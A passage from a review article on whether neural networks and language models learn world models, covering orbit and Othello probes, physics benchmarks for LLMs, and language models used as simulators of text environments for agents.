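| Network | Lattice of 5, R-IB | Lattice of 5, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
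| RNN | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

Here too, the networks almost always predicted legal moves but scored poorly on a stricter test. Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks group together states that allow the same next moves, such as floors 2, 3 and 4 of the lift. To check, they calculated D-IB separately for pairs of different states that allow the same moves and pairs that allow different ones. For the Othello transformer, it was 0.46 for the same-move pairs and 0.63 for the others. D-IB was lower for same-move pairs in all five networks and both worlds. When the researchers fine-tuned networks to output the whole board, the boards often had mistakes but still allowed the right moves.

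A network may also get a low D-IB score in Othello even though it represents the board well. The coin tosses give unrelated labels to two boards that differ by a single disc, but such a network would tend to give similar boards similar answers, which lowers its score. R-IB is a cleaner measure here because two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should always get the same answer.

These networks look better when tested on more natural tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned them to judge, for example, which colour has more discs on the board. Training on Othello games raised the transformer's accuracy on this task from 75% to 96%, and it helped all five networks on all three such tasks. So the networks had learned something about the board that they could reuse.

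Vafa and colleagues also report that networks with better scores on the probe did better on these tasks, but their published numbers show the opposite. They combined the scores as R-IB/(1 − D-IB) and gave the correlations with accuracy without their signs, as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96. All three are negative when calculated from their tables. The main cause is an RNN with no Othello training, which answered almost arbitrarily and so had a D-IB of 0.99. The probe may still measure something important about a network, but these results don't show that it predicts success on new tasks.

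### Bins that hide the map

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure with orbits partly to the 7,000 bins. A network starts with a random list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Neighbouring bins therefore start out as unrelated as distant ones, and the network has to learn from the data which bins are close together.

Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of the original network, which its developers had released. The probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. When they drew a circular orbit using the embeddings, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. They called this a "deal breaker", because a network must be able to measure distance to calculate a force that depends on it.

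That goes too far, because the network predicts positions almost perfectly and so must use the bins accurately somewhere, even if the embeddings don't lay them out in a line. The probe covered only the embeddings, not the activations in later layers, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the map could be stored nonlinearly.

Their experiments show that bins make a clean map harder to learn. In small networks trained on one-dimensional oscillations, the map's error (1 − R²) grew with the number of bins to the power 1.33 and shrank with the amount of data to the power 1.15. Doubling the number of bins therefore required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good.

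The alternative is to give the network coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this and found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues found that this was because small errors build up during a rollout, and the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. Bins limit this by rounding each prediction to a permitted value. Liu and colleagues instead added random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, networks using continuous coordinates beat those using bins at every dataset size tested.

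### Ellipses from 100 steps, forces from two

Even with continuous coordinates, networks with access to 100 past positions did not represent force precisely. Liu and colleagues therefore varied the context length, the number of past positions available to the network. Under Newton's laws, two positions should be enough to predict the next one.

Let r(t) be the planet's position, v its velocity and a its acceleration, which is F/m for a planet of mass m. Over a short time Δt,

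- r(t + Δt) ≈ r(t) + vΔt + ½aΔt²
- r(t − Δt) ≈ r(t) − vΔt + ½aΔt²

Adding these cancels the velocity and leaves

r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt) ≈ (F/m)Δt²

The left-hand side is called the second difference. The next position is therefore 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + (F/m)Δt². The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the third corrects for the force.

Suppose a planet circles a star at distance 1, in units where GM, the gravitational constant times the star's mass, equals 1. Let the time step Δt be 0.2. The last two positions are (0.980, −0.199) and (1, 0). Continuing in a straight line would take the planet to (1.020, 0.199), but it reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference is about 0.04 towards the star. Dividing the unrounded difference by Δt² (0.04) gives an acceleration of 0.997, close to the true value of 1. A network given only the last two positions has to include this 0.04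 shift to predict the next position accurately.

Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the strength and direction of the force. They also probed for quantities that describe the ellipse, namely the lengths of its two axes and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points along the long axis and shows how elongated the orbit is.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the ellipse |
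|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Liu and colleagues call the two-step network Newtonian and the 100-step network Keplerian. Networks with intermediate context lengths fell between the two. The longer context also gave more accurate forecasts, which they attribute to the ellipse method being less sensitive to noise.

The result for force is less informative than its R² suggests. If a network's activations contain the last two positions and an accurate prediction of the next, a weighted sum of the three gives the acceleration, regardless of how the network made its prediction. All the stars in this dataset had the same mass, so two positions generally determine the whole orbit, and a two-step network could in principle work out the ellipse before predicting the next position. The force therefore comes close to failing Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's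 "emergent" condition, which excludes quantities that are easy to calculate from the output.

The ellipse is better evidence. Reflecting an orbit through the star reverses the sign of every coordinate but leaves the lengths of the ellipse's axes unchanged. A weighted sum of the coordinates would also change sign, so it can't give those lengths, and the network must have computed them.

The second difference also suggests why the original network would have had trouble working like Newton. In one week, the sun's pull shifts Earth by about 0.0145 AU from a straight-line path, and each bin is 0.0143 AU wide. For Jupiter, the shift is about a twenty-seventh of a bin. Rounding therefore hides most of gravity's effect over two weekly steps, so a network has to combine many positions to detect it. Fitting a curve to the whole history is a sensible way to do that.

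### Is Kepler's description a world model?

Liu answers yes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the work. People can predict the flight of a ball without solving Newton's equations, and several different models can fit the same observations equally well. On this view, training a network only to predict orbits does not favor a model based on forces over one based on ellipses. *From Kepler to Newton* judges the Keplerian network less favorably, describing it as a curve-fitter that lacks the mechanism behind the motion.

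*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) also credits Kepler with more than curve-fitting, because he could derive the planets' apparent positions in the sky from a compact geometric model. For a single planet, the ellipse and the planet's place on it contain almost all the information in Newton's description. Kepler's third law relates an orbit's size to its period. Combined with Newton's laws, it gives the star's mass in solar masses as M = a³/T², where a is half the long axis in AU and T is the period in years. For example, a planet with an a of 4 AU and a period of 4 years orbits a star of 4 solar masses. The planet's acceleration at any point on its orbit can then be calculated from the star's mass.

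In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa says that Kepler's and Newton's models worked essentially equally well on one task, but that Newton's ideas could "generalize to new tasks". If a passing star pulled a planet onto a new path, the planet's old ellipse would no longer describe its motion, but the law of gravitation would still apply. Liu accepts that the geometric description fails for chaotic motion, and suggests that training on more varied physical systems might move networks closer to learning Newton's laws.

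Liu and colleagues did not test how their networks handle such changes or whether the networks use the decodable quantities. To test the latter, they could have overwritten the ellipse in a network's activations with one from another orbit and checked whether the predicted planet moved onto the new ellipse. Without such an intervention, "Keplerian" and "Newtonian" describe only what a probe can find. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show that probes can decode a system's state from a model with inaccurate dynamics. They took a perfect simulator of a pole balanced on a moving cart and added noise to its rule for the next state. Probes still recovered the state perfectly at every noise level, but a controller that planned with the simulator performed worse as the noise increased.

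A similar caution applies to *JEPA-Anything* (2026), which describes a predictive network trained on positions and velocities from simulated orbits. The network's internal components oscillate at frequencies proportional to the orbit's size to the power −1.4991, almost exactly the −1.5 of Kepler's third law. But the planets themselves move at those frequencies, so any network that reproduced the timing of each orbit would show the same pattern, even if it hadn't learned the law that connects the orbits.

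### Does fine-tuning destroy what it measures?

The inductive bias probe has to change a network's weights to test it. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) argue that these changes erased physical knowledge the network already had. They repeated the orbit experiment but kept the trained network's weights fixed and fitted only a linear probe for the force.

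| Method | Correlation with the true force |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw positions | 0.45 |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 |
| Fine-tuning the last layer | 0.65 |
| Fine-tuning the whole network | 0.05 |

Fine-tuning greatly changed the later layers' activations and made it harder to find the planet's speed and its distance from the star in them. For Jupiter, the correlation was about −0.9, so the fine-tuned network had the force roughly backwards. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass.

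Force is therefore easier to decode from the network than Liu and colleagues' argument about the poor map would suggest. But the linear probe in the table was trained on 10,000 orbits around stars of many masses, while the network was fine-tuned on only one stellar mass, so part of the gap could come from the data. The single-mass explanation also fits only some of the original results. Vafa and colleagues used only the sun to test the direction of the force, but for the test that produced the five false laws, they describe 9,000 training systems with stars from half to five times the sun's mass.

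Internò and colleagues also didn't recover Newton's law in full. Their best formula for the probe's output was 0.1/r² plus a leftover term that depends on the distance and the star's mass, whereas Newton's law multiplies 1/r² by both masses. In a simpler formula from the same search, the force increases with distance. The probe also did badly on Venus and got the strength of the force wrong for Uranus. They tested only whether the force can be decoded from the network, so their results don't show that the network uses it to predict orbits.

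Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) also used fine-tuning as the test in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, but changed how the network learns. Their transformers also had about 109 million parameters, but trained on only 100,000 orbits. The researchers then fine-tuned each network on 25 known forces per orbit and measured the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles. The average was 0.34 for an ordinary network and 0.54 for one that used positions relative to the star and had also learned to predict how its own activations would change from one time step to the next. Each figure comes from a single pretrained network.

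Both scores are low for such an easy question. Gravity always points from the planet to the star, so a network can find its direction by subtracting one position from the other, without knowing any law of gravitation. A network that fails at this after fine-tuning may have trouble with coordinates or with learning from 25 examples. Either problem could also explain the poor force vectors in the original experiment.

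Christou and colleagues also found that better forecasts don't always obey physical laws more closely. The angular momentum of an orbiting planet, which depends on its mass, speed and distance from the star, should stay constant. Adding a component that estimates each body's next movement from the positions and motions of the others cut the average squared error in position from 0.20 to 0.06 AU². But it also increased the drift in the predicted planets' angular momentum from 0.45 to 0.61 on the researchers' scale. Training an ordinary network to report angular momentum improved both measures, although the results varied widely between training runs.

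### The same question for general language models

All of these networks learned from simulated coordinates or moves in a simple world, not from ordinary text. A general language model's training text includes Newton's law many times, so the question is whether the model applies the law when the prompt doesn't mention it.

Vafa and colleagues ran a small test of this with three reasoning models released in the first half of 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They couldn't fine-tune these models, so they put the examples in the prompt. Each prompt listed 450 positions of a planet orbiting a sun and gave an "outcome" for ten of them. The outcome was the strength of the force, but they didn't tell the models this. The models had to predict the other 440 outcomes.

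Most of the predictions were poor across the five solar systems tested. Symbolic regression found simpler formulas than it had for the orbit network, but again did not find Newton's law.

The prompt contained enough information to solve the task. In the published example, multiplying a known outcome by the squared distance from the sun gives 0.0212 each time, so anyone who noticed the inverse-square pattern could calculate the missing values. The models may not have identified the quantity as a force, or may have identified it but made mistakes in writing out 450 values. Telling them that the outcomes were forces would have distinguished between these explanations. Far more capable models have since replaced all three, so the result is weak evidence of how current language models would perform.

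## How well do language models predict physical events?

A ball dropped from 20 metres lands after about two seconds, ignoring air resistance. A language model could reach that answer in at least three ways. It could recall the answer, since similar problems are common in textbooks. It could write down the equation h = ½gt², where h is the height and g is the acceleration due to gravity, and solve it for the time t, perhaps by running code. Or it could track the fall, updating the ball's height and speed over many short intervals until the height reaches zero. Only the third method is a rollout, and the model could do it in its written working or in its activations. If the model writes a simulation program and a computer runs it, the computer does the tracking.

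A wrong answer sometimes shows which method a model used. Suppose g is 10 metres per second squared, and a model calculates the fall of a dropped ball in half-second steps, keeping the speed fixed during each step. It would get 15 metres after two seconds, whereas the equation gives 20. A right answer is less informative, so researchers change the question in ways that should affect the methods differently.

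| Route | What should cause errors | What should matter less |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | An altered law of physics | How long the event lasts |
| Equations | An event with no simple formula | How long the event lasts |
| Step-by-step tracking | A long event, because errors build up | Whether a simple formula exists |

### Exam questions

Most physics tests for language models are sets of written questions, which favour recall and the use of equations. Several are now saturated, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the test to tell them apart. One is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level questions in physics, chemistry and biology, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field score 65–74%. *DiscoverPhysics* (Wiemann, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best models scored over 90% by May 2026. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy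 in Parallel Physical Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) describes the school-level mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated too.

*Probing the Critical Point (CritPt) of AI Reasoning* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduced a much harder set of research-level physics problems. Epoch AI notes that the problems are original and unpublished, so a model can't have memorised the answers. In late 2025 The Decoder reported that the two best models at the time, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, scored 9.1% and 4.9%. Several generations of models have come out since, and Artificial Analysis, the firm that ran the tests, notes that the benchmark has since been revised. Even a high score on CritPt would mainly show skill at deriving results, which need not involve following an event through time.

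### Counting pulleys

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, adapted a test that psychologists use to study how people imagine machines at work. They gave four models, the newest from November 2024, the source code for drawings of pulley systems. The models had to estimate each system's mechanical advantage, the factor by which it reduces the force needed to lift a weight. The answer was always a whole number from 1 to 5, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The models were right 23–26% of the time.

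The models' estimates of mechanical advantage depended most on the number of pulleys. More pulleys often mean a greater advantage, but the researchers had added some that only redirected the rope. The models therefore seem to have used a rule of thumb instead of working out how the rope carries the force.

Two follow-up tests used pairs of systems with matching parts, so the models couldn't succeed by counting parts. When one system worked and the other was a random arrangement, the models picked out the working one with an F1 score of 0.8. (F1 combines precision and recall, and guessing between two options gives about 0.5.) When the other system was properly connected but passed no force to the weight, the score was 0.46, no better than guessing. Only this second comparison requires following the force from the hand to the weight. The scores are now out of date, but the test design is still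 useful. *Probing Mechanical Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2024) likewise suggests that shortcuts may explain why models that accept images did better on pulleys than on gears and liquids.

### Laws that no textbook contains

Zhang wrote observations from three worlds with unfamiliar physics so that recall would not help the models. In one, force is proportional to speed instead of acceleration, so a falling object never speeds up. Another follows Aristotle's mechanics. In the third, "Decay World", swings, temperatures, spins and orbits all shrink by 1% per second, even without friction. The models tested were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the results date from July 2026.

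The prompt listed 10 to 12 observations in everyday language and did not state the law. A model had to infer the rules, restate them precisely, and then predict what would happen in new situations, using only its own earlier text at each stage. The three models each made five attempts per world. Of the 15 attempts in each world, 6 passed all the stages in the first world, 6 in Aristotle's and none in Decay World.

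In Decay World, the models made 60 numerical predictions. All 60 had the right direction of change, but 23 had the wrong amount. The most common mistake was to treat energy as the quantity that decays, which nothing in the observations supports. For example, if a spring's swing starts at 10 centimetres and shrinks by 1% per second, it is 10 × 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 3.7 centimetres, after 100 seconds. If the energy shrank by 1% per second instead, the swing would still be 6.1 centimetres, because energy is proportional to the square of the swing. Multiplying the swing by 0.99 for each second avoids this mistake, so the errors look more like familiar equations applied by default than failures to track the system over time.

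The score of 0 out of 15 understates how well the models predicted, because an attempt passed only if every prediction was right. Four independent predictions with a 62% chance each would all succeed about 14% of the time. Errors in the rules could also carry over to the predictions, but they can't explain every failure, because three attempts passed both earlier stages and still failed at prediction. It is also not always obvious which ordinary equations a model should stop using, since Decay World keeps normal gravity and most of normal mechanics.

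Wiemann and colleagues had models run experiments in 22 simulated worlds with unusual forces. Some worlds have hidden particles or forces that vary over time. A model places particles, chooses when to measure them and receives slightly noisy positions. After several rounds, it submits an explanation of the law and a Python function that predicts how particles move. The model passes if the function's squared error is below 10% of the variance in the true paths and another language model, using an expert's marking scheme, gives the explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

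In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds in a single attempt and 50% at least once in five attempts. GPT-5.5 passed 22% in a single attempt and 36% at least once in five. Both models' functions were very accurate on typical worlds, GPT-5.5's more so, but the models' explanations scored only about 0.6 on average. The networks trained on orbits showed a similar gap between prediction and explanation.

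This tests the equation route, because the submitted code makes the prediction. *PhysMent* (2026) similarly places models in a physics engine with 26 tools, and argues that they should have to choose what to measure. Writing the code can itself be difficult. *Training and Benchmarking Code Generation for Physics-Inspired Animations* (2026) found that models had difficulty writing programs that correctly animate a described event.

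### Collisions that break the rules

In *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025), Sreekumar and Boddeti tested whether models can infer an altered physical law from example videos. They animated collisions between coloured cubes, cylinders and spheres. They gave a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, up to three example videos followed by the first frame of a new one. They then asked it a four-option question about the outcome, such as what happens to the red cube's speed. Some sets of videos followed real physics, while others broke it, for instance by showing a moving object carry on at full speed after hitting an equally heavy one at rest.

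Thirteen open models with 1 billion to nearly 25 billion parameters averaged between 23% and 71% accuracy on ordinary collisions when given no examples. With three examples, three exceeded 98%. Most did worse under altered physical laws, although one, Qwen2-VL, still scored above 90% on nearly all of them. The researchers also tested five GPT and Gemini models, giving each two examples. The table shows the accuracy (%) of three of these models, all now superseded.

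| Altered law | GPT-4.1 mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving object keeps its full speed | 5 | 17 | 71 |
| Object gains vertical speed from a vertical wall | 32 | 34 | 98 |
| Objects spin after a head-on collision | 69 | 60 | 95 |
| Moving object takes on the other's appearance | 52 | 68 | 98 |
| Only red objects break momentum conservation | 7 | 17 | 16 |
| Only red objects pass through others | 7 | 16 | 11 |

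GPT-4.1 mini's score of 5% is far below the 25% expected from guessing, which suggests that it kept applying ordinary physics. High scores on the spinning objects are weak evidence that a model adapted to a new law, because several open models wrongly predicted spin in ordinary collisions too.

Each example had included a video, the question and the correct answer. When Sreekumar and Boddeti removed the question and answer, accuracy fell sharply for almost all the open models. When they kept that text but paired it with frames from unrelated videos, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point in 87% of cases. For most of the laws, every question in a set has the same answer in different words, so a model can copy the answer's meaning and ignore the collision. Much of the apparent success with altered laws probably came from this copying.

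Ten people each saw one video per set, or four for the laws about red objects, without the answers. They did well on most sets but, like the models, had trouble with the laws about red objects. The comparison is rough because each person answered only one question per set.

The researchers also examined the internal activity of two of the open models. They fitted linear probes to the activations of InternVL3-1B, which had done poorly, and the probes distinguished altered from ordinary laws with over 90% accuracy once the prompt contained an example. The model's answers made little use of this information. However, an example answer such as "the speed stays the same" identifies the altered law, so the probes may have detected those words rather than a representation of the collision. The researchers also measured attention, the weight a layer gives to each token when it combines information.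 In the last layer of Gemma 3 12B, image tokens received about a tenth as much attention as text tokens. This low attention to images is consistent with the results with unrelated videos, but the researchers did not intervene on the activations to test whether it causes the failures.

### Right answers, impossible descriptions

In *World Models in Words*, Bourigault (2026) tested seven vision-language models on questions about diagrams of inclines, circuits, collisions and other scenes. Along with its answer, each model had to describe the initial situation, the change and the law behind it, and the resulting situation. A program then checked whether the description matched the diagram, obeyed physics and agreed with the answer.

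The errors fall into nine types:

- following the wrong object;
- misstating the initial state;
- getting a relation wrong, such as which objects touch;
- omitting or reversing a force;
- predicting an impossible change;
- misjudging the effect of an action;
- confusing before and after;
- using the wrong unit or scale;
- giving an answer that contradicts the description.

The most common errors were impossible changes, at 28% of invalid descriptions, followed by misstated initial states, at 22%. The table gives the results from May 2026.

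| Model | Right answers | Valid predicted changes | Right answers with an invalid description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76% | 68% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 72% | 61% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 49% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60% | 47% | 33% |
| InternVL3-78B | 58% | 44% | 34% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 42% | 30% | 42% |

The last column is a share of the right answers only, so Claude Opus 4.7 gave a right answer with a valid description about 62% of the time overall.

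Some of the descriptions marked invalid may be valid. When people judged 400 descriptions, they accepted about a fifth of the changes that the program marked as impossible, and the program missed a quarter of the changes they judged impossible. Part of the check matches keywords. It counts "right" and "accelerates" as positive and "left" and "decelerates" as negative, and requires the force and its effect to have the same sign. That rule would reject a correct statement that a rightward push decelerates a cart moving left.

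Bourigault also gave models parts of the correct description to find out where they went wrong. GPT-4o was 19 percentage points more accurate with the correct initial state and change than with the initial state alone, so predicting the change was a weakness. For Claude Opus 4.7, adding the correct change lowered accuracy by 13 points, perhaps because the supplied format interfered with how it normally processes the problem. The method is therefore less useful for locating the strongest models' errors.

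The smallest Qwen model improved after it was trained to prefer the valid description in pairs that differed by a single physical error. The proportion of its right answers that came with invalid descriptions fell from 42% to 25%, and its accuracy rose from 42% to 44%. It also preferred the valid description in 79% of pairs with kinds of planted error that were not in its training pairs, and in 71% of pairs built from errors it had made before this training. These results suggest that it learned more than the patterns in its training pairs, though some of the improvement may come from wording that suits the checker.

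Bourigault does not treat the descriptions as a record of how models reach their answers. A model could reach an answer first and then generate a physically plausible description to match it.

### Forecasting from numbers in the prompt

A list of readings without words gives a model much less to recall. In *LLMs learn governing principles of dynamical systems*, Liu, Boullé and colleagues (2024) gave such lists to LLaMA-2, a 2023 language model, without extra training. Each list had about a thousand successive values, written as three-digit numbers separated by commas. The model's probabilities for the first digit of the next number form a histogram with ten bars. The probabilities for the second digit split each bar into ten, and those for the third digit split them again. The researchers could then compare the whole forecast, including its uncertainty, with the true distribution.

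One test used the logistic map, a simple rule for population growth that produces chaotic sequences:

next x = 3.9x(1 − x)

The researchers nudged x by a small random amount before each step. A nudge's effect on the next value depends on the slope of the rule, 3.9(1 − 2x). At x = 0.5 the slope is zero, so the next value is almost certain. At x = 0.1 the slope is about 3.1, so the rule roughly triples the nudge. The 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 forecast both the average next value and this changing uncertainty well, and its errors shrank as the history grew.

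"Governing principles" in the title is still too strong, because a model could forecast well without representing the formula. A history of a thousand readings contains many values close to the current one, and the model could estimate the average and spread of the next reading from the numbers that followed those values. Liu, Boullé and colleagues found that, on sequences that moved at random between four states, the model's errors fell in much the same way as those of a method that just counts how often one state follows another.

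*Context parroting* (2025) uses copying as a baseline that a model should beat before anyone claims it has learned the dynamics. The method takes the last few readings, finds the earlier stretch that matches them most closely, and copies what came next. Suppose the readings from the first section's spring are 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5. The last two, 1 and 0.5, also appear at the start, where −0.5 follows, so the method correctly predicts −0.5. Matching two readings instead of one shows which way the mass is moving. Copying would do worse on a spring with friction, because each swing is smaller than the last and the copied forecast would overestimate it.

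Later work extended this kind of forecasting to quantities that vary in both space and time, such as the temperature along a rod. *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025) found that accuracy improved with a longer history and worsened when the readings came from a finer spatial grid. When the model predicted many steps in a row, its error grew as a power of the number of steps, which is slower than exponential growth. Longer histories also improved the Qwen3 forecasts in which Song and colleagues found activations that correlated with energy. A longer history gives a model more evidence about the physical law but also more to copy, and either could explain the improvement.

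### From a correct forecast to an internal simulation

If a model predicts the right amounts under an unfamiliar law, and it could not have got them by copying an example or an earlier stretch, recall is unlikely to explain the result. The model must have something that works like the law, at least for those cases. It could still have used a formula that skips the steps in between, as it could with the spring. For a ball moving at constant speed between two walls, a model could find the position after 100 bounces by dividing the total distance travelled by the length of a round trip and keeping the remainder.

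Researchers could distinguish the routes by asking a model for the ball's position immediately, without written working or code, and varying the number of bounces. A 40-layer model has too few layers to work through 100 bounces one at a time before its first word, just as the eight-layer Othello network has too few to work through 60 moves that way. If the model's answers were as accurate after 100 bounces as after two, it would have to be using a shortcut. Accuracy that fell steadily with each extra bounce would fit tracking better, but large numbers also make the division harder, so the test would need a comparison with plain arithmetic of the same difficulty.

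A more direct test would combine prediction with intervention. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) describes Interphyre, an environment that can save and restore the exact state of a simulated scene, so researchers can run the scene again with one change, such as moving a ramp. They could then swap the part of a model's activations that seems to represent the ball's path between the two versions, as Liao and Cao did with energy, and check whether the predicted landing place changes accordingly. If the swap also changed the predicted times and collisions along the way, that would be much better evidence of an internal simulation than a correct final answer.

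## Can a language model stand in for a simulator?

Text adventures, shopping websites and computer terminals all accept an action and return text. A language model can stand in for any of them by reading the action and writing the reply. Researchers can then compare its replies with those of the real system.

### Predicting what an environment will show

Researchers call this task next-state prediction. Let o₀ be what the environment shows at the start, aₜ the action at turn t, and oₜ the reply to it. The model has to compute

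ôₙ = f(o₀, a₁, o₁, …, aₙ₋₁, oₙ₋₁, aₙ)

where ôₙ is its prediction of the reply to the latest action. In a rollout, the model's own earlier predictions replace the real replies in the history.

Despite its name, next-state prediction usually means predicting an observation, which can reveal much less than the state. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent (here, a language model that chooses the actions) deleting report.txt. The terminal prints nothing useful, so its reply is easy to predict. But if the agent tries to open the file many turns later, the terminal should return an error. A model standing in for the terminal can predict that error by keeping an up-to-date record of which files exist, or by looking back for the deletion when the file comes up again, and its replies alone don't show which it did.

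### GPT-4 as a game engine

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, tested GPT-4 on 31 text games about everyday science. They gave it the complete state of a game, as a structured list of objects and their properties, and asked for the state after one action. GPT-4 therefore didn't have to infer anything hidden or remember earlier turns. In most conditions, they also gave it the rules.

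The researchers separated the direct effects of an action from the changes that the environment then makes on its own. Turning on a sink directly changes only the sink's setting, but the water then fills a cup in it. In cases where something changed, GPT-4 predicted at most 77.1% of direct effects correctly and at most 49.7% of the environment's own changes. When it predicted both together, its best score was 59.9%. The errors were mostly in properties that require arithmetic, common sense or scientific knowledge, such as temperature. A pendulum's swing is most like the environment's own changes, because it continues without any further action.

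Wang and colleagues calculated that GPT-4's accuracy would fall below 1% after ten steps, since 0.599¹⁰ is about 0.006. The calculation assumes that something changes at every step and that errors are independent. It also counts a rollout as a failure if any property of any object is wrong, even if the agent never uses that object. GPT-4 is now several generations old, but the calculation is still a good reason to test whole episodes as well as single steps.

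### Five environments and an exact match

In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested language models as replacements for five text environments, first with only a prompt and then after fine-tuning. For the fine-tuning data, they recorded GPT-4o acting in the real environments, with 40,000 episodes each for ALFWorld, SciWorld and TextWorld, and 70,000 for WebShop. For StableToolBench, they used 160,000 existing pairs of requests and replies.

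The table shows the percentage of replies that matched the real one exactly, including whether the task was now complete.

| Environment | What the model simulates | Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | 64.7 | 77.0 | 99.9 |
| SciWorld | Simple laboratory experiments | 56.8 | 73.1 | 98.6 |
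| TextWorld | Text adventures | 17.7 | 49.1 | 70.6 |
| WebShop | A shopping website | 58.8 | 56.7 | 79.1 |
| StableToolBench | Replies from software tools | 0.0 | 0.0 | 48.9 |

In ALFWorld and SciWorld, the model also received a description of the starting state that the agent couldn't see. In ALFWorld, this listed the contents of every closed cupboard, so the model only had to keep track of changes, not guess what was inside. In the published SciWorld example, the entries for the kitchen, living room and sewer are copies of the bathroom's, so the description is less complete than intended.

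Exact matching penalises different wording as well as mistakes about the world. If a game prints "You open the drawer" and the model writes "The drawer is now open", the model scores zero. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge this for TextWorld, where they treat exact match as a lower bound.

Li, Wang and colleagues' own results suggest that the problem is wider. Without examples, GPT-5 matched only 13.1% of SciWorld's replies, while the much weaker GPT-4o mini matched 40.7%. Yet when the same two models played SciWorld as agents, GPT-5 completed 68% of the tasks and GPT-4o mini 13%, so GPT-4o mini is unlikely to have known more about how the laboratory works. GPT-5's match rate rose to 49.4% with three examples, which can show how a game phrases its replies but can't teach much about heat or electrical circuits. They interpret the improvement from examples as models adapting their knowledge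 of how environments behave, but much of it may be a change in phrasing.

Differences in wording can't fully explain these results, though. For StableToolBench, the researchers also calculated an F1 score based on the words shared by the predicted and real replies. No prompted model scored above 14%, whereas the fine-tuned Qwen model reached 79%.

### Replaying the actions in the real environment

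Li, Wang and colleagues used a second measure, the consistency ratio, that doesn't depend on wording. An agent attempts a set of tasks in the real environment, then attempts them again with the language model writing every reply in place of the environment. The researchers take the actions from the simulated attempts and replay them in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replayed actions divided by the agent's success rate in its first, real attempts.

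Suppose the model simulates a mug in a drawer that is actually empty. In the simulation, an agent takes the mug, puts it on the table and completes its task. When the researchers replay the agent's actions in the actual environment, the attempt fails because there is no mug in the drawer.

The table gives average success rates for seven agents, with the fine-tuned Qwen model as the simulator.

| Environment | Real environment | Inside the model | Replayed | Consistency ratio |
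|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

WebShop was the hardest to simulate because its search results depend on a large product catalogue, which the model can't deduce from the history. When the researchers began the rollouts with real search results, the ratio for GPT-4o rose from 0.56 to nearly 1. The model could therefore simulate browsing and buying fairly well once it had the product facts.

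A ratio near 1 is weaker evidence than it might seem. The ratio compares two success rates, so an agent could succeed at different tasks in the two settings and still get a ratio of 1. The ratio can also exceed 1. It doesn't measure whether individual replies are accurate, so a false description of a shelf doesn't affect it if the agent never goes there.

Replaying the actions in the real environment is still essential, because actions that succeed in a simulation may fail there. Long and colleagues tested a language model that simulated ALFWorld from a prompt alone. The agent completed 97% of its tasks in the simulation and 93% in the real environment, but only 3% of the simulated attempts worked when replayed in the real environment.

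In their example of a failure, the agent used the command "put", which ALFWorld doesn't accept, instead of "move". The simulator reported success anyway, and everything it generated afterwards followed logically from an event that couldn't have happened. Since the household tasks generally involve putting an object somewhere, this one mistake could account for many of the failures. The low ratio may therefore be due more to errors about ALFWorld's commands than to errors about how household objects behave.

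### New rooms and unfamiliar agents

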